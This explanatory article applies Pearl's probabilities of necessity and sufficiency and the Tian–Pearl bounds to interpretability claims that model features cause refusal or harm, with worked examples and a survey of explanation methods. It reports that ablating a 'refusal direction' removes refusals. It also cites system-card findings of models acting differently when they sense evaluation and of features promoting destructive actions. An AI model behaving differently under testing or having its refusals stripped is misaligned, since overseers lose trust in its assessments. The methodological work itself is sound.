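# The probability of necessity and sufficiency as a measure of which features cause refusal, deception or harmful capability

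## What it means to say that a feature causes a behaviour

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of cases in which an outcome would occur if a possible cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. Judea Pearl defined it alongside two related quantities, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS), and in 2000 Jin Tian and Pearl derived the limits that data place on all three. The cause may be a drug and the outcome a recovery, or the cause may be a component inside a language model and the outcome something the model does, such as declining to help with a crime.

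Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, often claim that one component of a model causes refusal or that another causes deception. Their evidence is usually an experiment in which they removed or added the component and the behaviour changed. How strongly the experiment supports the claim depends on what they changed and which outcomes they counted.

### Activations and features

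A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Each layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Information therefore passes between layers mainly through the residual stream, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model converts the final state of the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A token with a higher logit is more likely to appear.

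A single neuron's activation is rarely easy to interpret, because the neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Diera and Scherp (2026) note in their account of the field in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many activations at once. The simplest is a direction, a fixed set of proportions among the activations, which can be strongly present at one token and absent at the next. Another comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Diera and Scherp used dictionaries of 32,768 units. A "feature" is a direction, a unit of this kind, or a set of either, that someone proposes as a cause of behaviour.

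For example, chat models refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced this behaviour to one direction in each model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to find such a direction. The refusal direction is the average activation at a fixed token position on prompts that the model should decline, minus the average at the same position on harmless prompts.

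That method finds a difference between two sets of prompts, which shows only a correlation. The direction might track alarming words without affecting whether the model refuses. Researchers intervene on the direction to test whether it does.

### Taking a feature out and putting it in

Ablation removes a feature's contribution while the model runs. In the 2024 refusal experiments, researchers ablated the refusal direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, at every layer and token. Other versions replace the activation with zero or with its average over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

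In steering, the researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations at a chosen strength and lets the model respond. For example, adding the refusal direction when a user requests a cake recipe can make the model refuse. The strength matters because adding the direction too strongly turns any model's output into nonsense.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run of the same model. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

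Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to plain ablation because it is more targeted. The Colosseum prompt is in English, mentions a landmark and asks for a location. Zeroing an activation disturbs the output if the activation matters for any of these. Replacing the activation with its value from a prompt about the Louvre changes only the landmark. A similar test for refusal would pair "How do I kill a Python process?" with "How do I kill a house guest?" and copy the refusal feature's value from one run to the other.

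### How removal came to stand for necessity

Patching can run in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe each in causal terms. Noising replaces the feature's value in the house-guest run, where the model refuses, with its value from the Python run. If the model stops refusing, the feature was "necessary to maintain" the behaviour. Denoising inserts the feature's value from the house-guest run into the Python run. If the model then refuses, the feature was "sufficient to restore" the behaviour. Ablation belongs with noising, since both test what breaks a behaviour. Steering resembles denoising, since both add something and test whether the behaviour appears.

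Heimersheim and Nanda stress that removing a component and inserting one are not symmetric tests. If either of two components can trigger a refusal alone, removing one leaves the refusal in place, but inserting one is enough to produce it. They also limit each result to the prompts used in the experiment and don't extend it to behaviour on other prompts.

In use, "necessary" and "sufficient" soon lose their qualifiers. *PatchLens* counts an activation as causally sufficient to produce the source behaviour in the target context if patching it in makes the output "shift toward" that behaviour. But an output can shift towards "Paris" and still be "Rome". In the 2024 refusal paper, ablating the direction lowered refusal on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it induced refusal on harmless ones. The paper concludes that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", without specifying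 in that statement which prompts were tested or how much refusal changed.

### The measurement and the verdict

The experiments nearly always measure something that varies by degree. A common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of an alternative. For refusal, it might compare the token that opens an apology with the token that opens a helpful reply. Another common measure is the refusal rate over a set of prompts.

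An effect measured by patching one component may not stay the same when other components change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers a case where patching one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, shifts a logit difference by 0.5. Patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if another head upstream had changed, because the experiment never tests both changes together. When Kadu and colleagues tested the missing combinations for one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the median change in the effect was 2.62% of its typical size. The effect was therefore nearly constant for that pair, but showing this required an extra experiment.

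Equal changes in a logit difference can also have unequal effects on behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A small change will turn refusal into compliance on a prompt where the model nearly complied anyway, but the same change may have no visible effect on a flagrant request. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise using continuous measures for exploration, though they accept yes-or-no accuracy for confirming a finding, since whether the model gets the question right is in some sense what people care about. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or how the contrasting prompt is constructed could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

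Published claims tend to be yes-or-no, such as that a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, or that it "mediates" the behaviour. A *binary patching outcome* is a yes-or-no answer of this kind for the feature as a whole, obtained by reducing graded scores over many prompts to a single result. Whether the model refused a particular request is also a yes-or-no matter, but it is a fact about one run, not a summary of graded scores.

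Diera and Scherp ablated and injected sparse-autoencoder units tied to relations between words, such as opposites, and measured the effect on a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. They reported the average change in the probe's logit difference, along with a flip rate and a drop rate. The flip rate is the share of examples that the probe assigned to the relation after injection minus the share before, so an example that moves towards the relation cancels one that moves away. The drop rate is the share of examples that the probe classified correctly before ablation but not afterwards. It is counted example by example, so nothing cancels. In their list of contributions, they claim only "probe-level necessity/sufficiency", and they make no claim about the text the model produces.

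Papers that run similar interventions on similar features can also differ in whether they claim mediation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* adds refusal directions and projects them out, much as the 2024 experiments did. The 2024 paper claims mediation, but this one describes its interventions as tests of "representational relevance" and disclaims any intention to establish causal mediation.

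Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that the gap is widespread. They audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which the causal claim follows from the data. Five of the ten offered a score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without separately stating any such assumptions. A further check of 30 papers, based on titles and abstracts, also found no dedicated section. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and make no claim about the overall rate in the field. Still, they are right to distinguish what changed under the intervention from why that change identifies a cause.

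### Potential outcomes and response types

A standard way to define causation in statistics is to compare potential outcomes, which are what would happen in a given case under each setting of the cause. Lin and Liu trace this approach to Donald Rubin and Paul Holland. For one prompt and one feature, the two potential outcomes are what the model would output with the feature and what it would output without it. The feature caused the refusal of that prompt if the model refuses with the feature and would have answered without it.

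Suppose for now that the model gives the same output every time it runs under the same settings. Every prompt then falls into one of four response types.

| Response type | Output with the feature | Output without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The feature causes refusal | Refusal | Answer |
| The feature prevents refusal | Answer | Refusal |
| No difference: the model always refuses | Refusal | Refusal |
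| No difference: the model never refuses | Answer | Answer |

PNS is the share of prompts in the top row. We cannot calculate that share from a pair of refusal rates alone, as an example with three prompts shows.

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email, a forged prescription and a way to pick a neighbour's lock, and the refusal direction is active on all three requests. The model refuses the first two and explains how to pick the lock. With the direction ablated, it refuses only one of the three. The refusal rate has fallen from two in three to one in three, so it would be natural to report that ablation lowered refusal.

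The direction's effect depends on which request the model now refuses. If it refuses the prescription, the direction caused the refusal of the phishing email and made no difference to the other two requests. If it refuses the phishing email, the direction caused the refusal of the prescription instead. If it refuses the lock, the direction caused both of the original refusals and had been preventing a third. The refusal rates are the same in all three cases, although the direction caused one refusal and affected one prompt in each of the first two cases, and caused two refusals and affected all three prompts in the last.

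Anyone with the prompt-by-prompt records can look up which of these happened. A reader who has only the two rates cannot.

Some evidence suggests that the row for prevention is not always empty. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term "anti-steerability" for inputs that move in the opposite direction to the intended one, and reported that almost half the inputs did so in many of its more erratic datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering raised the average logit difference for every way of constructing the steering vector, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that line up with examples of a concept but usually reduce its expression when added.

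These figures mostly measure shifts in a score, and a sample whose logit difference drops slightly may well produce the same answer as before, which would put it in a "no difference" row. The 29% to 43% range is therefore not an estimate of how often a feature prevents a behaviour, but it does show that a sizeable average effect can coexist with opposite effects in many individual samples.

### Why developers' safety assessments raise the stakes

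Loose claims about what a feature does used to have little effect outside the research literature. They matter more now because developers use interpretability methods in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* said that its evaluations used tools from mechanistic interpretability "for the first time". By April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was citing steering experiments as causal support for its account of destructive actions, and reporting that the same features could promote a transgression in some contexts and inhibit it in others. Not every use involves an intervention. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, investigators judged how far the alignment assessment could be trusted by reading the model's activations without changing them.

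In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested alters its behaviour, "neither direction nor magnitude". The card does report that 43% of audit transcripts showed internal signs of such awareness connected to a concrete choice. To decide how much to discount the audit, a reader also needs to know how many of those transcripts would have shown worse behaviour if the model had believed the situation was real.

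Suppose a developer finds that suppressing a feature halves the rate of a dangerous action in testing. The remaining cases might all be ones the feature didn't affect. But some might be new cases, in which the feature had been preventing the action. If so, deploying the suppression as a safeguard would also introduce dangerous actions that the original model would not have taken.

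## The three probabilities and the bounds on them

The requests for a phishing email, a forged prescription and lock-picking instructions give values for two of the three probabilities. The model refused two of the three requests before ablation and only one after. If the remaining refusal was one of the original two, the direction was necessary for one of those two refusals, so PN is 1/2, and the model refused one of the three requests only with the direction present, so PNS is 1/3. If the model instead refused the lock-picking request after ablation, PN is 1 and PNS is 2/3. PS has no value in either case because it concerns prompts on which the feature was absent and the model did not refuse, and the example has none.

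### Definitions

In the usual notation, x means that the feature is present and y that the behaviour occurs, while x' and y' mean that they are absent. A subscript marks an intervention. So y_x means that the behaviour would occur if someone set the feature to present, and y'_x' means that it would not occur if someone set the feature to absent. P stands for a share of prompts, and a vertical bar reads "among those where". Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), defined the three quantities as follows:

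- PN = P(y'_x' | x, y). Among prompts where the feature was present and the behaviour occurred, this is the share in which the behaviour would not have occurred without the feature.
- PS = P(y_x | x', y'). Among prompts where both were absent, this is the share in which setting the feature to present would have produced the behaviour.
- PNS = P(y_x, y'_x'). Among all prompts, this is the share in which the behaviour would occur with the feature and would not occur without it.

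PN and PS can differ widely. In one of Pearl's examples, a fire in a room would not have broken out without oxygen, but nobody would accept the oxygen as an explanation, since rooms full of it rarely catch fire. Many components of language models are like the oxygen. If ablating a component leaves a model unable to write a coherent sentence, the model cannot write a refusal either, so the component has a high PN for refusal. But its PS is low, because amplifying it while the model answers a request for a cake recipe would not make the model refuse.

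One equation ties the three together:

PNS = P(x,y) · PN + P(x',y') · PS

PNS is a weighted sum of PN and PS. This follows from consistency, the condition that setting a feature to the value it already has leaves the output unchanged. On some prompts, the behaviour would occur with the feature present but not with it absent. By consistency, the behaviour occurred in the ordinary run on such a prompt if the feature was present, and did not occur if the feature was absent. Every such prompt therefore belongs either to the group where the feature and the behaviour were both present or to the group where both were absent. PN is the fraction of the first group made up of such prompts, and PS is the same fraction for the second. Weighting each by its group's share of all prompts and adding them gives PNS.

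Consistency is nearly trivial for a patient who would have taken the same pill anyway, but for a feature it depends on the intervention. Steering every prompt to one fixed strength overwrites the feature's value on prompts where it was already present at a different strength, and this may change the output.

Pearl also defined a probability of disablement, the share of all occurrences of the behaviour that would disappear if the cause were absent. It is easy to confuse with PN. If a model sometimes refuses when the feature is absent, those refusals count in the denominator of disablement but not of PN, so disablement is lower. A statement such as "ablation eliminated 60% of refusals" is closer to disablement than to PN.

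### Courts and the doubling of risk

Pearl began from the legal standard that a court should find for the plaintiff if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the harm. He reads this as a claim that the probability of necessity (PN) exceeds one half. Epidemiologists had already faced the same problem in deciding whether an exposure caused a disease, and in 1989 James Robins and Sander Greenland gave a counterfactual account of what they called the probability of causation. Nobody can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed, so researchers have to infer the probability from rates in groups of people.

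Courts have often relied on a shortcut. They compare the rate of disease among exposed people with the rate among unexposed people, and look for a ratio, the relative risk, above 2. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, a sequel that kept the title, worked out when this is justified. If nothing else influences both exposure and disease, then

PN ≥ 1 − 1/(relative risk)

and a relative risk above 2 puts PN above one half. If 30 in 1,000 exposed people fall ill and 10 in 1,000 unexposed people do, the relative risk is 3, and at least two thirds of the exposed patients would have stayed well without the exposure. But the formula gives only a minimum. An exposure that causes some cases and prevents others can have a relative risk below 2 and still be responsible for most of the cases among exposed people. Tian and Pearl therefore describe the rule as conservative.

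Some judges have nevertheless treated the threshold as a requirement. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court in New York excluded testimony on causation and held that sufficient epidemiologic evidence requires a relative risk greater than two. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's list of decisions, includes the case.

Some also object to using group rates for individuals at all. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for US judges, explains that epidemiology addresses whether an agent can cause a disease, not whether it did so in a particular person. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark argued that group rates leave out characteristics specific to the plaintiff. Tian and Pearl reply that this standard, taken to its extreme, would require describing the plaintiff in such detail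 that PN became either 0 or 1. They think the law requires only a judgment based on the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist. A language model run without randomness is close to the extreme case, since a researcher with access to the model can run the same prompt with and without the feature.

### What an experiment alone allows

Suppose that a developer publishes rates for a feature that is naturally present on half of a set of prompts. In ordinary runs, the figures (invented for this example) are:

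| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature naturally present | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Feature naturally absent | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The developer also intervenes by setting the feature to present on every prompt. The model then refuses 55% of the prompts, so P(y_x) = 0.55. With the feature set to absent on every prompt, the model refuses 20%, so P(y_x') = 0.20.

Leave the ordinary runs aside for a moment. When the feature is present everywhere, the model refuses two kinds of prompt: those where the feature causes refusal and those it always refuses. When the feature is absent everywhere, the model refuses those where the feature prevents refusal and, again, those it always refuses. Hence

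causes + always = 0.55

prevents + always = 0.20

Subtracting removes the prompts the model always refuses and leaves causes − prevents = 0.35. That is the average effect. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, describes it in the same way, as the share of "responders" minus the share of "contrarians". PNS is the share of prompts where the feature causes refusal, so it equals 0.35 plus however many prompts fall under prevention. It cannot be less than 0.35. Nor can it exceed 0.55, because all of those prompts are among the ones refused with the feature present. They are also among the 80% that the model answers with the feature absent, but here that limit is looser. In general,

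max[0, P(y_x) − P(y_x')] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y_x), P(y'_x')]

Any value in this range fits the experiment. If the value is 0.50, for example, the model always refuses 0.05 of the prompts, the feature prevents refusal on 0.15, and the model never refuses the remaining 0.30. None of these shares is negative, and together they reproduce both rates.

The range reflects uncertainty about how often the feature prevents a refusal, from never at the lower end to 20% of prompts at the upper end. In the extreme case the average effect is zero, and the feature may neither cause nor prevent refusals, or may do both equally often. Maringgele illustrates this with an imaginary school programme that leaves average results unchanged while helping between 12% and 23% of the students. The 12% would require data beyond a randomised trial, because when the average effect is zero, a trial alone gives a lower bound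 of zero.

### Adding the ordinary runs

The ordinary runs help because, by consistency, each one shows one of the prompt's potential outcomes. If the feature was naturally present and the model refused, the model would also have refused that prompt in an experiment that set the feature to present.

Out of every 100 prompts, 50 naturally contain the feature, and the model refuses 40 of those 50. If the feature were absent from all 100, the model would refuse 20. Of these 20, 8 naturally lack the feature, so the other 12 are among the 50 that naturally contain it. At most 12 of the 50 are therefore refused both with and without the feature. At least 2 must be, because 40 and 12 add up to 2 more than 50. The feature was therefore necessary for between 28 and 38 of the 40 refusals, which gives a PN between 0.70 and 0.95.

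The same subtraction works for the half of the prompts where the feature was naturally absent. With the feature set to present everywhere, the model refuses 0.55 of all prompts. Prompts that already had the feature account for 0.40 of that, which leaves 0.15 from the half without it. In ordinary runs, the model refused 0.08 from that half. The prompts refused both with the feature added and in ordinary runs can make up anything from 0 to 0.08, so adding the feature would newly produce refusal on 0.07 to 0.15 of all prompts. Dividing by 0.42, the share of prompts where feature and refusal were both absent, gives a PS between 0.17 and 0.36.

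Adding the two halves gives PNS a range of 0.35 to 0.53, slightly narrower than the 0.35 to 0.55 from the experiment. The same steps with symbols in place of numbers give the general formulas, the Tian–Pearl bounds. In these formulas, a is P(y_x) and b is P(y_x'), the two experimental rates. The rate of the behaviour in ordinary runs, P(y), is r, and m is the share of ordinary runs in which feature and behaviour are both present or both absent.

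| Quantity | At least the largest of | At most the smallest of |
|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0; a − b; r − b; a − r | a; 1 − b; m; a − b + 1 − m |
| PN | 0; (r − b) / P(x,y) | 1; (1 − b − P(x',y')) / P(x,y) |
| PS | 0; (a − r) / P(x',y') | 1; (a − P(x,y)) / P(x',y') |

The formula for PN contains the rate with the feature ablated but not the rate with the feature set to present, so an ablation experiment and a set of ordinary runs are enough to bound PN. A steering experiment and ordinary runs are enough to bound PS. With only experiments or only ordinary runs, PN and PS could each be anywhere between 0 and 1.

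Ordinary runs barely narrow the bounds on PNS in the refusal example, but such data can narrow bounds much more in other cases. In a shorter conference version of their paper, Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit against a drug's manufacturer over the death of a Mr. A, who chose to take the drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. That relative risk of about 1.14 would suggest, on its own, that the manufacturer was probably not responsible. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. If users and non-users are equally numerous, deaths among non-users amount to 1.4% of all patients, which is exactly the share who would die if nobody took the drug. Every user who died would therefore have survived without it, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers.

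The same figures apply to a Mr. B, who has survived without the drug and is thinking of starting it. His risk is PS, which lies between 0.2% and 3.1%. The 0.2% seen among users and the 1.6% in the trial are not his risk, because both describe other groups of people.

A high PNS can also mislead when reported alone. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, simulate a vaccine trial in which 53% of people escape a virus with the vaccine and 48% without it. The trial puts PNS between 0.05 and 0.52. Adding 1,500 people who choose for themselves whether to take the vaccine, of whom only 300 escape the virus, narrows the range to 0.33 to 0.41. Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective, because at least 33% of all people would escape the virus with it and catch the virus without it. But the average effect is only 0.05. Subtracting that from PNS gives the share of people who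 would escape the virus only if they did *not* take the vaccine, which is between 28% and 36%. The vaccine therefore harms nearly as many people as it helps. Anyone who reports PNS for a safety feature should also report the share of cases in which the feature prevents the behavior.

### The linear program and what "sharp" means

Tian and Pearl obtained their bounds by computer. The four response types, each split by whether the feature is naturally present, give eight groups of prompts, whose shares of the total are the unknowns. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The ordinary runs supply three more equations. For example, the shares of "causes" and "always" prompts that have the feature must add up to P(x,y). The experiment supplies another two. Finding the smallest or largest PNS is then a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a sum subject to linear equations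 and inequalities. A computer program by Alexander Balke solved it symbolically, and Tian and Pearl stated the results without proof. Shu and Li (2026) recount in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that analytical proofs came about two decades later.

The bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or further assumptions. To show this for a particular value, it is enough to find sizes for the eight groups that match every published rate. Here is one set for the refusal example, per 100 prompts:

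| Response type | Feature naturally present | Feature naturally absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature causes refusal | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| The feature prevents refusal | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The model always refuses | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| The model never refuses | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Where the feature is naturally present, the model refuses 30 + 10 = 40 prompts, as it should. Setting the feature to present everywhere gives 40 + 15 = 55 refusals, and setting it to absent everywhere gives 5 + 15 = 20. In this version, PNS is 0.40, PN is 30/40 = 0.75, and PS is 10/42 ≈ 0.24. Other versions fit the published rates equally well.

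Sharpness assumes that the rates are known exactly. Estimating them from a small sample adds error, which widens the range further. More detailed data can narrow the range. For example, a researcher can compute bounds for each group of similar prompts and average them, an approach that *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) examines.

### What exogeneity and monotonicity add

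Exogeneity is the condition that the behaviour's potential outcomes do not depend on whether the feature was naturally present. In symbols, P(y_x) = P(y | x) and P(y_x') = P(y | x'), so ordinary runs give the same rates as an experiment. A researcher with data from both can check this. In the example, the model refuses 80% of the prompts where the feature is naturally present, but only 55% when the developer sets it to present everywhere, so exogeneity fails. Such failures should be common for features, since a flagrant request may activate the feature and also lead to refusal by another route.

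If exogeneity holds, the observed rates can replace the experimental ones in the bounds on PNS, so no experiment is needed. Dividing these bounds by P(y | x) gives bounds on PN, and dividing them by P(y' | x') gives bounds on PS. Shu and Li point out that once an experiment has supplied the rates, ordinary runs add information only when exogeneity fails.

Someone who had only the ordinary runs and treated them as an experiment would calculate a PS between 0.76 and 0.95, when the correct range is 0.17 to 0.36. They would wrongly conclude that switching the feature on usually produces refusal.

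Monotonicity is the condition that the feature never prevents the behaviour. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It removes one of the four response types and turns the bounds into single values:

PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x')

PN = [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y)

PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x',y')

These are the lower bounds from the table, apart from the zeros. Assuming monotonicity therefore means reporting the lowest value the data permit as if it were the true value. If exogeneity also holds, PN equals 1 − 1/(relative risk), which epidemiologists often call the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to that name because one can't attribute anything to a cause from a ratio of observed rates without defending both assumptions.

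For the refusal example, the results compare as follows.

| Data and assumptions | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 0 to 0.82 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Experiment only | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Both | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Both, assuming monotonicity | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary runs, wrongly assuming exogeneity | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.76 to 0.95 |

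In the version above with a PNS of 0.40, the feature prevents refusal on five prompts per 100. Assuming monotonicity, as in the monotonic row, would put that number at zero and would also miss five prompts per 100 where the feature causes refusal. The two errors cancel in the average effect, so the experiment cannot detect them.

Monotonicity can be partly tested. If it holds, the ordinary rate of the behaviour must lie between the rate with the feature absent everywhere and the rate with it present everywhere. Li and Pearl's vaccine example fails this test, since only 20% of people escaped the virus when they chose for themselves, against 48% and 53% in the trial. The refusal example passes, with 0.48 between 0.20 and 0.55, but the data are still consistent with the feature preventing refusal on as many as 18% of prompts. Passing shows only that monotonicity is possible. Steering often moves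 individual inputs the wrong way, so a researcher who assumes monotonicity for a feature should have evidence from individual prompts.

### More than two values

Features and their effects rarely have just two values. A researcher might set a feature to absent, weak or strong, and sort the outputs into full help, partial help and refusal. Each of the three settings can lead to any of the three outcomes, so there are 27 response types instead of four. Balke's method needs a separate unknown for every combination of response type and natural setting. That makes 81 unknowns when the feature and the outcome each have three values, 1,024 when they each have four, and 100 billion when they each have ten.

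Shu and Li proved that simple formulas give the sharp bounds for any number of values. Their version of PNS is the share of cases that would show a stated outcome under each of several settings, such as full help with the feature absent, partial help with it weak and refusal with it strong. Suppose that in experiments these outcomes occur on 80%, 70% and 90% of prompts. The exceptions, at 20%, 30% and 10%, cover at most 60% of prompts in total, so between 40% and 70% of prompts would show the whole pattern. Ordinary runs may narrow this range, as in the two-valued case, and *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) narrows it further using information about covariates and intermediate steps.

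For a continuous outcome such as a harm score, the simplest approach is to set a threshold. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables* (Kawakami, Kuroki and Tian, 2024) defines PNS as the share of cases in which the outcome would fall below the threshold at one level of the cause and reach it at another. In its example, a patient's blood sugar would stay under a limit with one dose of insulin but exceed it with a smaller dose. For a feature, PNS depends on the threshold and on the two feature strengths being compared, so a claim has to state all three. Given exogeneity and a suitable form of monotonicity, PNS is again the difference between two rates, here the rates at which the outcome reaches the threshold at each strength.

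Kawakami and colleagues also allow several causes and several outcomes at once. A set of features can serve as the cause without being ranked, but the outcomes need a rule that ranks every combination of their values. One such rule is to compare the first outcome and use the next only to break ties. For outputs scored on both harm and deception, this would mean giving one score absolute priority over the other, usually for no good reason.

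With a single threshold of 7, a score that drops from 7.1 to 6.9 counts as a success. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to require a larger change. Among cases with the cause and a high outcome, its version of PN is the share in which the outcome would have been low without the cause. Monotonicity is no longer enough to determine this probability, because it fixes the direction of each change but not its size.

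Suppose that exogeneity holds and 60% of outputs score 7 or more for harm with a feature present. Without it, 10% score 7 or more and 30% score 4 or more. From these rates alone, anywhere from 50% to 100% of the outputs that score 7 or more with the feature would have scored below 4 without it. Monotonicity lowers the upper limit to 83%. Chaoge and colleagues suggest a different assumption, that the scores with and without the cause tend to rise together, which seems plausible if some prompts invite harmful answers whatever the feature's value. In this example, it narrows the range to 50% to 70%. How closely the two scores are related can't be determined from the rates, so that assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the prompts.

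## How explanation methods have used these probabilities

Researchers who explain machine-learning predictions have used all three probabilities, mostly to rank the parts of an input by how much each contributed to the output. They can run a model on the same input with and without a feature, but there are several ways to remove a feature. The word "women" in a sentence could be replaced with "oranges", "surprises" or a gap, and the model's answer may depend on which. Explanation methods remove features in different ways, and several compute a quantity that has the same name as Pearl's but a different definition.

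### Scoring the parts of an input

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), Watson, Gultchin and colleagues tried to bring the existing tools into one framework. The cause is a "factor", any yes-or-no property of an input, such as a loan applicant being female. The outcome is the model's prediction. The researcher chooses a distribution of inputs, typically by taking one input and replacing some of its values with those of a reference input. Sufficiency is then the share of inputs with the factor that receive the prediction, and necessity is the share of inputs with the prediction that have the factor. Watson and colleagues liken the two to precision and recall, the standard measures of a classifier's accuracy.

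These quantities differ from Pearl's, which compare two settings of the cause in the same case. The refusal example from the previous section shows the difference. Out of every 100 prompts, 50 naturally contained the feature, the model refused 48, and 40 fell into both groups. If the distribution consists of the ordinary runs, sufficiency in Watson and colleagues' sense is 40/50, or 0.80, and necessity is 40/48, or 0.83. Pearl's PS lies between 0.17 and 0.36, and his PN between 0.70 and 0.95. Watson and colleagues prove that their framework can reproduce Pearl's PN and PS if the researcher builds the distribution from counterfactual runs, but both are then kinds of sufficiency, and Pearl has no counterpart to their necessity.

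The framework also clarifies what Shapley values measure. These values, which the popular tool SHAP estimates, divide a prediction among the input's features. The calculation holds a subset of features at their actual values, draws the rest from a reference distribution and averages the model's output. For a yes-or-no output, that average is the share of draws on which the model outputs yes, which is the subset's sufficiency as Watson and colleagues define it. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding the feature to a subset raises this share. Like the average effect, it can therefore be zero for a feature that produces the output on some draws and prevents it on as many others.

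Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, searches for the smallest factors whose sufficiency passes a threshold. On 100 loan applications with a threshold of 0.9, a rival method, Anchors, returned factors that fell below the threshold for 14% of the applications, and LENS did so for none. This is expected, because LENS checks every combination of features for sufficiency. Checking them all takes so much computation that LENS is limited to inputs with few features, and Watson and colleagues had to reduce spam emails to about ten features.

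One of their smaller examples shows how much the result depends on the replacement word. A sentiment classifier wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. Deleting a word usually means substituting a placeholder for unknown words, but this classifier treated the placeholder as positive, so they used "plate" instead. Changing "read", "forget" or "movie" to "plate" turned the label negative. The placeholder might have left the label positive, making the same words look unnecessary.

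Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, estimated how necessary and how sufficient a word is for a classifier to label a sentence hateful. They did this by replacing words with plausible text. For a good classifier, "women" should have fairly high necessity in "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

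Balkır and colleagues removed a word by masking it and having a version of the language model GPT-2 fill the gap with one to seven tokens. They trained this model only on neutral text, because a model trained on all kinds of text might fill a gap beside "Muslims" with an insult, and the insult would then affect the classifier's label. Necessity is roughly the proportion of rewrites that change the label when the word is replaced, and sufficiency is roughly the proportion that preserve the label when the word is kept and other words are replaced.

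Balkır and colleagues follow Pearl's formal definitions, but the scores they compute are proxies. PN concerns sentences that contain the word and that the classifier labels hateful. To save computation, they don't check that a rewritten sentence is still labeled hateful before they replace the word. PS concerns sentences that lack the word and that the classifier labels not hateful, and they rely on the neutral rewrites to make that label likely. Many rewrites also replace several words at once, and the method divides the credit for a changed label equally among them, even if only one was responsible.

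The scores still predicted classifiers' mistakes. Balkır and colleagues trained six classifiers and tested them on HateCheck, a collection of sentences designed to expose errors. In one classifier, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" had 0.29. That classifier wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, compared with 2% of those about women. Low necessity was associated with a different error, flagging insults aimed at objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both words flagged 37% of these insults, while the one with the highest, at 0.96 and 0.97, flagged none.

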